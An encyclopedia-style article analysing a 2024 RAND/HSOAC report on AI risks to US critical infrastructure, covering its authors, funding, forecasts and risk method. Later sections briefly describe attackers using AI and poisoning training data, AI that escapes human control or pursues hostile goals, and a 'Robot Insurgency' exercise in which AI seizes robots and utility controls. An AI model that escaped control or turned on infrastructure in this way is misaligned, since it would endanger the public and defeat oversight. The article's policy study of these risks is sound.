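# The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center's 2024 report on artificial intelligence and critical infrastructure

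## The report, its authors and the center that produced it

*Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis: Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure* is a 22-page report on how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect American power grids, water systems, hospitals and other essential services over ten years. Daniel M. Gerstein and Erin N. Leidy wrote it, and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC) published it in April 2024. RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization, operates HSOAC as a research center for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

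Gerstein and Leidy worked from three questions, which appear in NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), a summary by the National Information Standards Organization:

- How available will AI applications for critical infrastructure be in the next ten years?
- How will the factors behind that availability, from scientific maturity to regulation, change over the period?
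- What risks and scenarios is AI likely to present for critical infrastructure?

These questions cover both how a utility could use AI to monitor or control its own equipment and how an attacker could use AI against that equipment. Three years earlier, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) had already named both the danger of compromised or poorly designed AI systems and the danger that unfriendly nations or criminals would use AI to increase their capabilities.

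### Critical infrastructure and the agencies that protect it

Critical infrastructure is the US government's term for systems and assets whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. The government sorts them into 16 sectors, including energy, water, transportation, healthcare, financial services, food and agriculture, and parts of manufacturing.

Private firms own much of this infrastructure, according to *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, the technology website prog.world's paraphrase of Gerstein and Leidy's report. Companies therefore often decide whether to let software balance a power grid or schedule railway repairs. DHS has binding powers in some areas. The Coast Guard, part of DHS, issued a rule in 2016 that requires certain high-risk port facilities to control access with electronic and biometric checks. It then delayed the rule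 for facilities that handle some dangerous cargoes in bulk, according to RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024). For much of the other infrastructure, federal agencies advise, assess and share information.

Each sector has a lead federal agency, known as its sector risk management agency. These agencies work with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure as a whole. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes this coordination in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024). The work was pressing when the center's report came out. GAO notes that in February 2024, federal agencies and international partners warned that hackers sponsored by China were trying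 to position themselves inside infrastructure systems so they could attack during a major crisis or conflict.

DHS brought together 22 agencies in the reorganization that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its work on risk still reflects their separate origins. The OECD's *Country case study* of the United States, part of a study of how governments handle emerging risks, draws on a September 2024 interview with a DHS official, who said that no dedicated office in the department assesses risk across the whole of homeland security. CISA has a team for emerging risks to infrastructure, and other components use methods suited to their own missions. The department therefore has a clear use for outside analysts who can apply one method to many technologies.

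### A research center and its client

HSOAC is a federally funded research and development center, which an outside organization runs under a long-term government contract to give an agency independent analysis. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish such centers, acting through the head of the department's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate. RAND runs HSOAC and three other federally funded centers, and HSOAC projects can draw on RAND's research staff of around 1,000. HSOAC was still operating in August 2026, when a RAND staff profile listed Eric Landree as its acting director.

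DHS pays for HSOAC's work task by task, and the department and the center must both agree to each task. The amounts in RAND's annual report add up to about $86.2 million for fiscal 2023. The Federal Emergency Management Agency provided the most, $37.1 million. The Science and Technology Directorate provided $22.2 million, about a quarter of the total, and CISA provided $5.3 million. This money paid for many kinds of studies, including some on school security and the effects of climate change, so the amounts reflect how heavily each part of DHS relied on the center but don't include a separate cost for the AI report.

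HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the contract behind these tasks as a sole-source award, made to RAND without competition. The listing gives a ceiling of $495 million for the whole contract and $10 million for any single order. Under its "cost plus fixed fee" terms, the government covers RAND's costs and adds a set payment. The Science and Technology Directorate placed a fairly small order with RAND in June 2025, worth up to about $1.5 million.

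HSOAC's independence is therefore limited. DHS has a say in every question the center studies for it, but RAND controls how its researchers reach an answer. RAND reviews the quality of its own publications, says that it makes methods and findings public "whenever possible," and promises clients candor even when the findings are unwelcome. The annual report offers only a weak test of that promise. One study concluded that DHS's official vocabulary contained harmful terms, but the civil rights office that sponsored it had asked for help in changing the vocabulary. Another found that American forces lacked the capacity to sustain day-to-day Arctic operations at Russia's level, but its sponsor, the Coast Guard, had little reason to object to a case for more resources.

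None of this suggests that DHS pressured Gerstein and Leidy, and the department had no obvious reason to prefer one forecast of AI's progress over another. The arrangement probably had more effect on the report's framing. The questions the two researchers received were about attackers, failures and consequences inside the United States, which are the concerns of a homeland security department.

Gerstein had worked for the client, DHS. He served in its Science and Technology Directorate from August 2011 to December 2014, as deputy under secretary and as acting under secretary, and then joined RAND, according to a biography in the congressional record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Dr. Daniel M. Gerstein* (2017). He managed the directorate's $1 billion budget and led work on big data, cybersecurity and biodefense, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Daniel M. Gerstein*.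 He began his career in the Army. This background helps an analyst judge what DHS can use, but it also means that the lead author once helped run the directorate through which the department sets up its research centers. Leidy worked with Gerstein on another report in the same series, about engineered pandemics.

### The series on emerging technologies

The AI report is part of a larger HSOAC project. After an earlier effort identified and ranked new and evolving risks, HSOAC set out to define the risks of emerging technologies more closely. RAND says the project is meant to inform DHS about those risks, opportunities for research and development, and investments that could reduce the danger. The team also had to devise a method that would work across technologies. In *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, a later volume on crimes against children in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds),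 Gerstein (2025) describes the same task of developing a way to assess both a technology and its risks in a homeland security setting.

The companion volumes apply that method to very different threats. One of them, RAND's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, covers drones, both single aircraft and "intelligent swarms" that operate as a group. It assesses the technology and its risks over the next three years, three to five years out, and five to ten years out. These periods matter because a threat two years away calls for equipment and training now, while one eight years away may call for research. Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy (2024), in *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, examined the danger of someone starting a pandemic with an engineered virus.

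The Science and Technology Directorate is the most likely sponsor of the series, though the evidence is indirect. The directorate has a program on emerging risks and technologies, and the OECD lists intelligent swarms, synthetic pandemics, the metaverse and AI "as a threat vector" (a means of attack) among the subjects of the program's first round of work. The first three match HSOAC volumes almost word for word, and the fourth covers half of what Gerstein and Leidy examined. CISA is the other plausible sponsor, since the 2024 report is about infrastructure.

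A government interviewee told the OECD that DHS had tried structured assessments of emerging risks with RAND, but that the work was too slow, with ten papers taking three to four years. The OECD does not name the papers, but the description fits this series. In its case study, the OECD also judges the pace too slow for risks five to ten years away. By the time the last of ten such papers appears, about a third of the period covered by a ten-year forecast in the first will have passed. Delay is a bigger problem for AI, which changes faster than most of the other subjects in the series.

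### How Gerstein and Leidy assessed AI

Gerstein and Leidy first assessed technology availability, which is how ready and obtainable a technology will be at a given time. They based this on five factors, so a technology that works in the laboratory could still rate as hard to obtain if, say, the law or a lack of money stood in the way. They then analyzed risk, which they divided into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a water utility, the threat might be a criminal group, the vulnerability a pump controller that anyone can reach from the internet, and the consequence a city without clean water.

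The order of the stages makes sense. A scenario that depends on a technology nobody can obtain before 2040 is no danger within a ten-year horizon, however bad its consequences. Availability also affects both defenders and attackers, since a tool cheap enough for a small utility is cheap enough for many attackers too. However, if the authors misjudged how fast AI would mature, the error carries over into the scenarios.

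According to RAND's catalogue entry for the report, Gerstein and Leidy drew on writing about smart cities for evidence on how AI would enter infrastructure. A smart city uses sensors, networks and data analysis to run services such as traffic lights, electricity and waste collection. The choice was practical because few operators in 2024 had much experience with advanced AI controlling physical systems, while planners and engineers had been writing about connected cities for years. According to prog.world, Gerstein and Leidy regarded the first uses of AI in urban infrastructure as the early stages of a smart city, and used the smart city as a blueprint for what would follow in energy, healthcare, transportation, agriculture, disaster management and other fields. The technologies involved include machine learning, computer vision and robotics.

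That account needs some caution because the website's author promotes the products of Sber, a Russian bank, in the same passages that paraphrase the report. It is not always clear which statements come from Gerstein and Leidy and which come from the website. RAND does confirm that the report used smart-city literature.

Smart-city literature covers at length the services that a city government runs or sees every day. It contains little about dams, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and weapons manufacturers, which also belong to the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Much of it describes what planners hope to build, so it is more useful for learning where AI might be used than for learning how AI fails in use, which matters more to an analysis of risk.

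The report does not seem to cover the sectors one at a time. The applications prog.world picks out are examples: diagnosis in medicine, fraud detection in finance, predictive maintenance in transportation, and quality control in manufacturing. The report has 22 pages, so a full survey of the 16 sectors would have had little more than a page for each, even without the method or the forecast.

Researchers used a more systematic design in another HSOAC study, which assessed for CISA how climate change could disrupt 27 "national critical functions," such as supplying water. They followed five steps, from identifying the functions and hazards to rating the risk to each function and finding ways to reduce it. They concluded that all 27 would face at least minimal disruption by 2100, and that water supply and public safety could face moderate disruption as early as 2030. Officials can use such results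 to compare functions and decide where to spend first. But the results rest on decades of climate records and models, and nothing comparable existed for AI in infrastructure.

It is less clear how much the AI report draws on expert opinion. Other HSOAC teams have relied on it heavily. The Arctic study, for example, combined interviews with tabletop exercises for more than 70 participants. RAND's catalogue entry for the AI report lists only literature as a source, and neither RAND nor NISO mentions interviews, an expert panel or numerical scores. NISO relays only one forecast of how far AI will have advanced after ten years, and it is expressed as "very likely", not as a number. Scores would not have changed the nature of the evidence much, because without a record of past failures from which to calculate a frequency, a rating of four out of five is still an analyst's judgment.

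A study of this kind can identify plausible ways for AI to help or harm infrastructure and the conditions each depends on, but it cannot estimate how likely an attack is. An official who wanted to know whether AI endangers the water supply more than the banks would need a study more like the one on climate.

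## When the report expected AI to mature, and how the forecast stands

Gerstein and Leidy expected AI to spread through most of society, including infrastructure, without becoming much like a human mind. According to NISO's summary, their central forecast is that AI will "very likely still only have achieved ANI" at the end of the ten-year period, around 2034. ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, which performs particular tasks but lacks general ability. The forecast was part of their wider judgment of technology availability.

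### The five factors of availability

NISO lists the five factors behind that wider judgment but doesn't assess them separately. It also gives no dates within the decade, whereas the drone volume in the same series divides its ten years into three periods. prog.world's paraphrase includes remarks relevant to all five factors but doesn't group them by factor, so matching them takes some interpretation.

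Science and technology maturity measures how far a technology has moved from the laboratory to dependable use. According to prog.world, Gerstein and Leidy thought AI had matured only in narrow applications such as fraud detection. They expected it to improve over the decade as its component technologies improved, but not to become general.

The factor of use case, demand and market forces covers whether anyone has a use for the technology and will pay for it. Gerstein and Leidy seem to have had few doubts about AI on this factor. They expected it to become as common as the internet, mobile phones and satellite positioning, and thought it had already raised productivity at many infrastructure facilities.

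Resources include the money, skilled people, computing power and data needed to build and run the technology. prog.world concentrates on data. Developers need huge amounts of it, and errors become more likely if they neglect qualities such as accuracy and variety. Neither summary estimates the cost, which matters to a small water utility deciding whether to buy the technology.

Policy, legal, ethical and regulatory impediments count against availability. Gerstein and Leidy expected AI to run into many of the same problems as earlier information technologies, including cybersecurity, data protection and intellectual property. They gave some attention to copyright. Writers and artists object that AI developers use their work without payment, and developers might respond by leaving protected works out of their training data, which would deprive the models of useful information. Copyright is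 a more serious obstacle for a chatbot than for software that balances a power grid, which learns mostly from meter readings. Rules on safety and liability probably matter more to an operator, but the two summaries contain little about them.

The last factor, accessibility, is about who can obtain the technology, and it has the most direct bearing on attackers. Gerstein and Leidy expected attackers to become more numerous and more capable as AI spread. They cited OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as an example of a technology suddenly reaching the public after researchers had worked on it for years. Access has since widened a great deal. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a 16-year-old who used a custom AI system, run from a laptop, to solve open problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

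### The technologies on which AI depends

Gerstein and Leidy treated AI as a field that absorbs other technologies as they become available. NISO lists six that AI's maturity depends on: advanced chips and the means to make them, high-performance computing, machine learning, natural language processing, robotics, and important data that developers can gather and keep safe.

Several of these technologies depend on others. Advanced chips make high-performance computing possible, and developers use that computing power to train machine-learning systems, which find patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules. Natural language processing, which lets computers handle human language, now relies almost entirely on machine learning. A chip shortage would therefore slow progress in most of the field.

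Robotics and data, by contrast, hold back only some uses of AI. A bank can screen payments for fraud without a robot, but a utility needs one to automate substation repairs. Access to data is most limiting where the data is sensitive. The readings used to train a model to run a dam could also help a saboteur, so an operator has good reason not to share them.

The list is a sensible guide to what could delay AI, but less helpful for predicting what happens when several of the technologies advance together. Developers found that a single large model, trained mainly on text, could translate, write software, answer medical questions and plan a series of actions. A forecaster who judged each technology separately could easily miss that. RAND researchers have since studied one such combination, robotics with the most advanced AI, as a national security risk.

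### Why Gerstein and Leidy expected AI to stay narrow

The report sorts AI into three categories. Narrow intelligence is the lowest, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and artificial superintelligence would far exceed those abilities. According to prog.world, Gerstein and Leidy placed all existing AI in the narrow category but noted that some people saw early signs of AGI in a few applications.

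The report also compared AI with people on individual tasks. In prog.world's paraphrase, machine-learning models had already overtaken humans at recognizing handwriting, speech and images, and at reading and understanding language. The models had reached about 85 to 98 percent of human performance at common sense, basic mathematics and writing computer code.

These figures give the forecast only limited support. They show that AI was uneven in 2024, and a system can pass a dozen separate tests without being able to do a job that needs all twelve skills together. But one would also expect AI to surpass or nearly match people on this many different tests shortly before it reached general ability. A forecast for 2034 depends on how fast AI is improving, which a comparison at one moment can't show.

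AI improved very quickly at mathematics. When the report came out in April 2024, basic mathematics was still on the list of things AI did slightly worse than people. Thirty-one months later, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers and one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Others at HSOAC were also considering AI's future. Congress had required DHS to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, and RAND's annual report says HSOAC was helping with subjects that included accidental and deliberate threats from AI. Gerstein and Leidy's short study of infrastructure could reasonably leave the more extreme possibilities to that work, provided they lay beyond the study's ten-year horizon.

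Others at RAND were soon planning for the possibility that more general AI would come earlier. In March 2025, less than a year after the report, RAND vice president Jim Mitre testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI company announced "in the next few years" a model equal to a million of the best programmers. "At RAND, we are planning for it," he said. An organization can plan for something it thinks unlikely, so the testimony doesn't contradict the 2024 forecast. But it does suggest that planners should not have treated "very likely still narrow" as a reason to ignore the possibility of more general AI.

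### Whether the forecast has failed

The forecast is about 2034, so nobody can confirm it in 2026. It could be proven wrong sooner if AGI arrived before 2034, but by the more demanding definitions, AGI hasn't arrived.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His estimate of when it will arrive has moved closer during 2026, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he estimated three to five years, and by October two to three. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test" for AGI, which an AI would pass if it knew only the physics of 1911 and could work out general relativity.

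Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower threshold. He defines "Minimal AGI" as a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do, and he has long put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at about 50 percent.

If Hassabis is right, the 2024 forecast will prove wrong about five years before its end date. If Legg's even odds are right, the forecast was badly overconfident whatever happens, because "very likely" ordinarily means a chance of perhaps 80 or 90 percent.

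Other forecasters are much closer to Gerstein and Leidy. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean essay on whether such predictions can be scored, compares three groups. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts AGI in 2027 in his *State of AI Report 2026* but doesn't define it. The AI Futures Project predicts a more specific milestone, an AI that can take over an AI laboratory's coding work, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's leaders, expects it in 2028. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a definition that requires AI to outperform top-tenth experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date is 2050.

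With a median of 2050, half the panel expected AGI later than that, which is consistent with the report's forecast about 2034. But LEAP collected its answers in April and May 2026, before the mathematical results of the autumn, and forecasters of this kind have a poor recent record on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd had argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but even that article's figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low.

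Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. If Hassabis's two to three years stretch in the same proportion, the range runs from late 2028 to late 2035. This is a rough calculation, because an error measured over months may not carry over to years, but nearly all of the range falls before the end of Gerstein and Leidy's decade. On this evidence the forecast has not failed, but "very likely" is now hard to defend.

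Lee objects to "AGI 2027" because a prediction without a definition can't be scored. The forecast that AI will stay narrow has the same problem, since neither NISO nor prog.world gives a measurable line between narrow and general AI. Without one, someone could keep calling each new system narrow as long as it had any weakness.

### Whether "narrow" still describes AI

A fraud detector is narrow because it can't do anything else, whereas the leading models of late 2026 are general-purpose. VentureBeat reported that over ten days in November, AI systems contributed to the Riemann proof, a candidate theory of quantum gravity, a proposed new formulation of the Standard Model of particle physics, and proofs about the limits of efficient computation. General-purpose models also write software and work as agents, carrying out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision.

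They still fall short of what Hassabis means by AGI. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the October interview, says that Hassabis expects AGI to think consistently and produce original ideas, unlike present models. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still chose the problems, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody can check a decision about a flooded substation that way before acting on it.

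Today's systems fit neither category well because they are too broad to be narrow in the sense that Gerstein and Leidy's examples suggest, and too uneven to be general in Hassabis's sense. A scheme with only three categories classes everything short of AGI as narrow, so a reader in 2024 could expect the AI of 2034 to be a better fraud detector. For someone planning the defense of a power grid, the important change was the arrival of models that one person can use for many different tasks, which happened while the forecast was still formally correct.

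### How fast infrastructure operators are adopting AI

The evidence on how AI is used fits the report's forecast better than the evidence on what AI can do. In *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation*, a RAND study, Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues (2025) graded the AI in use in four sectors by how capable it was. Health care and finance were mostly at the lower levels, although some finance systems for trading, risk management and customer service showed signs of more advanced capability. Energy was also at the lower levels, but long periods of operation without human control were beginning to be explored in a few applications. Transportation had made some progress in that direction.

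S&P Global similarly finds that the most common AI applications in the energy sector are simple ones that aim for modest gains in efficiency. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report to which Gerstein contributed, found plenty of interest among operators. It described companies that wanted to bring new AI systems into all parts of their business, though doing so is evidently difficult.

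The delay mostly stems from obstacles to adoption rather than the models' capabilities. In a summary of plans for AI in British electricity networks, the UK government lists gaps in data, difficulty moving from pilots to daily operation, uncertainty about governance and trust, and a shortage of skills. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) still treated it as an open question whether language models can support emergency managers effectively, and whether purchasing and information technology rules are holding back adoption. These obstacles closely match Gerstein and Leidy's factors, especially resources and regulatory impediments, so their method of looking beyond the technology has held up better than their forecast of the technology.

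The British findings may not apply to American utilities, which answer to different regulators, and Buenaventura and colleagues published in September 2025, before the strongest current models existed. Surveys of approved systems also miss "shadow AI," the tools that employees use without their employer's approval. An engineer who pastes a fault log into an unapproved chatbot, for example, is using a general-purpose model for the plant's work. The 2026 paper *From Frontier to Shadow AI* is about such use in critical infrastructure.

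The slow timetable still looks about right for AI that directly controls pumps, turbines or signals. Operators replace such equipment over decades, and they can't release a flawed version to the public and fix it later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The timetable is much less reliable for attackers, whose tools have improved quickly and who don't need a regulator's approval, a trained workforce or a successful pilot project before using them.

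## How AI could harm or protect infrastructure, and what the report advised

Gerstein and Leidy described the dangers of AI through scenarios, each with a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence. DHS already broke other dangers into the same three parts, so its officials could compare an AI scenario with one about a bomb.

### How DHS defines risk

In its *Risk Lexicon*, DHS (2010) defines risk as the "potential for an unwanted outcome resulting from an incident, event, or occurrence," which depends on how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. For a deliberate attack, likelihood combines the chance that someone tries with the chance that the attempt succeeds. Analysts commonly use the chance of an attempt to represent threat and the chance of success to represent vulnerability. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives the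 usual short form:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

DHS illustrates the likelihood part with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an attempted attack is 5 percent, guards fail to stop an attack 10 percent of the time, and security equipment fails 30 percent of the time. An attack succeeds only if both defenses fail, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance of a natural disaster, the chance of damage from at least one of the two is 20.12 percent. The attack adds only 0.12 percentage points, so it deserves attention only if it would do far more harm than the disaster.

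This calculation assumes that guards and equipment fail independently, but an attacker might use AI to deceive the staff and disguise the malicious software in the same operation, so that both defenses fail together. With DHS's numbers, up to 10 percent of attempts would then succeed instead of 3 percent. Simple multiplication also ignores how attackers choose their targets. According to the lexicon, the probability of an event can depend on its consequences when people are involved, since a saboteur looks for the place where the damage would be worst.

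The formula is harder to apply to accidents because DHS defines a threat as something directed at a target and calls an undirected source of harm a hazard. A badly designed controller at a water plant is a hazard, but an analyst can still ask how often it goes wrong, whether anything catches the error, and what happens if nothing does.

According to the lexicon, analysts generally can't derive a precise probability for new or rare events from past frequencies. The formula is therefore most useful to Gerstein and Leidy as a checklist. An analyst can see without assigning any numbers that a scenario poses little risk if an attacker has no plausible way to reach the equipment, even if the consequence would be frightening.

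### Attack, failure and defense

NISO divides the report's scenarios into two use cases: AI that monitors and controls infrastructure, and AI that adversaries use against it. The first covers both AI's benefits and the harm it could do by failing, which are useful to consider separately.

According to prog.world, Gerstein and Leidy expected attackers to use AI at several stages of a cyberattack. AI could map a target's network, find weaknesses, write malware that antivirus scanners are less likely to catch, and help trick employees into giving access. Attackers could also train AI systems to adapt their behavior so that security staff make wrong decisions. Most of these techniques are familiar, and AI would mainly make them cheaper and faster and let less skilled people use them.

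The report discusses generative adversarial networks, which both attackers and defenders can use. A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One produces realistic fake data, the other learns to tell the fakes from genuine data, and each improves by competing with the other. A security team can use the second network to detect forged video or sensor readings, while an attacker can use the first to make forgeries that get past such a detector.

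AI could also do harm without an attacker, and Gerstein and Leidy thought problems would accumulate as cities put AI into more of their systems. They expected AI in infrastructure to go through the same early prototyping as GPT-4, whose developers had to correct problems with accuracy and consistency soon after its release. But a catastrophic failure in infrastructure could endanger people who never chose to use the product.

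The report also mentions extreme scenarios in which people lose control to machines or AI develops goals opposed to humanity's. According to prog.world's paraphrase, these outcomes may become more likely as AI becomes part of everyday life, but even mundane uses can do harm. Emphasizing mundane uses is reasonable in a study of infrastructure, because a mistaken valve command can contaminate water whether or not the software has goals.

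Attacks on an operator's own AI fall somewhere between the two use cases, because the operator runs the system but an adversary causes the failure, for instance by corrupting its training data. According to GovTech, a later DHS framework treats attacks on AI systems as one of three areas of risk, alongside attacks that use AI and design flaws. This three-part division is more useful to an operator because the remedies differ. Better testing can reveal a design flaw, but it may not stop someone from tampering with the data later.

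AI can help engineers design infrastructure, run it more efficiently and monitor it for safety. It can also help defend infrastructure against attacks. prog.world quotes Microsoft's October 2023 *Digital Defense Report*, which describes AI that interprets the signals an attack produces, ranks threats and adapts its response. Microsoft sees "great promise" in these techniques, but it sells security software, and a statement about promise is weaker evidence than a measured fall in successful attacks.

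### An example: forecasting electricity demand

Electricity supply must match demand at every moment, so grid operators need to know how much power customers will use. This is getting harder as grids become more complex, a change that RAND's *The Promise and Peril of AI in the Power Grid* (2024) attributes to rising demand and the move away from fossil fuels. According to prog.world, Gerstein and Leidy regarded AI as a key technology for managing the grid because it can learn patterns of use and forecast demand accurately. They also warned that AI enlarges a utility's digital footprint and gives hackers more points of entry.

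The report's example, as prog.world relays it, ends there. The following steps illustrate how the three parts of risk would apply.

The threat might be a foreign government's hackers, who want to be able to cause a blackout during a crisis, or a criminal group that wants a ransom. Both groups would have these motives without the forecasting system, but the utility may become a more attractive target if they learn that its operators rely on the system.

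The system's vulnerability depends on how the utility connects it. A forecasting system might take readings from millions of household meters, a weather service and a vendor's remote computers, and each connection is a possible way in. An attacker who can't reach the power plants might still alter the readings so that the system forecasts too little demand. An engineer who reviews the forecast before scheduling generators may notice that it is oddly low for a hot weekday, but if the forecast goes straight into scheduling software, people may not notice the error until supplies run short.

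Because grid operators keep generators in reserve, a modest error might only force them to buy expensive power at short notice. A large error during a heat wave could make them cut power to some customers, including those running water pumps and traffic signals. RAND's *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, a case study that draws on reports of real attacks, describes this kind of cascade, in which damage to one system disrupts others and spreads across geographic boundaries.

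According to DHS's lexicon, an organization can reduce risk by reducing vulnerability, consequences or both. A utility can do little about foreign hackers' intentions, but it could keep the forecasting system off the network that controls its equipment, check each forecast against a simple estimate based on past demand, and hold enough reserve to withstand a bad forecast. It could take all these steps and still use the forecasts, but the steps cost money, and automation saves money partly by removing human review.

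Widespread use of AI could harm an electricity grid even without an attack. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, modeled a grid with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. They found that the grid could become less efficient if enough players used AI, nothing constrained their choices, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. An assessment of one utility's AI forecasting system would miss this danger because each AI system could work as its owner intended.

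### What the report advised

Neither NISO nor prog.world lists formal recommendations from the report. Prog.world relays safeguards mentioned in the discussion but doesn't assign them to anyone, so the middle column of the table is an inference from who controls the work.

| Suggested safeguard | Who would have to act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| State the values and goals of AI platforms clearly | Developers, and operators that buy from them | A standard for judging whether a statement is adequate |
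| Develop constraints that stop AI from departing from human expectations and norms | Developers and control engineers | The actions to forbid |
| Learn more about the use of unsupervised machine learning | Researchers and those who fund them, including DHS | Research questions and a budget |
| Use generative adversarial networks to assess AI's credibility and detect fakes | Developers and security teams | The systems to protect and the accuracy required |
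| Balance efficiency against security | Infrastructure owners, many of them private firms | A level of risk that is too high |

Unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabeled data, is worth researching because such systems are harder to track. A research agency could easily turn that suggestion into a program. The proposal for constraints matters more to an operator, but it needs engineering detail because "human expectations and norms" could mean almost anything. At a water plant, for example, an engineer could build and test a separate controller that blocks any command from the AI that would push chlorine above a fixed limit.

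prog.world also relays a general standard: AI should be responsible, fair, traceable, reliable and governable. The list closely matches the ethical principles that the US Department of Defense adopted for AI in 2020. Traceability has an obvious use after an accident, when investigators need to know which data and instructions led to a decision. But the list doesn't tell a utility how long to keep its records or who should be able to shut a system down.

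Another RAND study from the same year, *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda et al., 2024), gave more specific advice. It advised energy companies to obtain the expertise to weigh the risks and opportunities of AI, and to tell the regulator in advance when they intend to use it. A regulator can check whether a company gave notice much more easily than whether it balanced efficiency and security.

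Gerstein and Leidy's safeguards are vague partly because advice that applies to every kind of AI in 16 sectors can't specify details such as a chlorine limit. But their vagueness leaves the hardest work to the sector agencies and operators, and a small utility may have nobody on staff who can do it.

### Later studies of the same risks

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the report of its workshop on AI and critical infrastructure in October 2024, six months after Gerstein and Leidy's report. CSET's overall judgment was similar, that AI may improve infrastructure, business operations and the tools that detect cyberattacks but will also bring new cyber threats. This is limited support for the earlier analysis, because Gerstein also contributed to the CSET report. Crichton and colleagues disclose that Microsoft paid for the workshop and its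 report. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the adoption of AI, but the views were the participants' own.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), HSOAC's study of the catastrophic risks that Congress had asked about, gives a fuller account of how AI fails. It covers six dangers, including nuclear war, asteroids and AI. Gerstein was on the team but worked on pandemics. The study describes AI as amplifying other dangers, "like pouring gas on a fire," because it has no physical force of its own. AI can do this when malicious people use it or when the systems fail in ways that are hard to avoid, detect and correct. These two risks match Gerstein and Leidy's concerns about attackers and about AI that runs infrastructure.

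Willis and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of failure that call for different remedies. In a specification failure, a system pursues the goal its designers gave it, but that goal doesn't match what they wanted. For example, a grid controller designed only to cut costs might keep too little power in reserve. In a robustness failure, a system works under normal conditions but breaks down under unfamiliar ones. A demand forecaster might fail this way in a heat wave hotter than any in its training data. More data could help the forecaster, but it wouldn't correct the controller's goal.

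The catastrophic risk study supports Gerstein and Leidy's reluctance to give probabilities. Willis and colleagues could estimate the chance of a supervolcano eruption at about one in 15,000 a year because rocks and ice preserve a record of past eruptions. For AI, they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling, and called the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain." They listed critical infrastructure among the systems that AI could destabilize.

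Their proposed safeguards are more practical than those in the earlier report. They include human oversight of decisions in high-risk areas, monitoring after a system enters service, and the ability to modify it or return to an earlier version. They admit that nobody has settled how to do the monitoring. They also point out that a company can profit from a complex model without bearing the consequences when one of its predictions harms someone. An infrastructure owner could address part of this incentive problem in its contract with the vendor.

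Willis and colleagues treated response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the routes to a global catastrophe are too uncertain. That is hard to accept for infrastructure, because a water utility can keep manual controls, spare parts and staff who can run the pumps without AI, even if it doesn't know exactly how the AI will fail.

Participants in a 2025 RAND exercise put much more weight on such preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which RAND funded from its own income and gifts, describes how they responded to a scenario called the Robot Insurgency, in which AI takes control of robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. They concluded that a successful response would depend on capabilities built before the crisis, and gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response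 plan. An exercise can show which decisions people would struggle to make in time, but it can't show that such a crisis is likely, because its designers choose the events.

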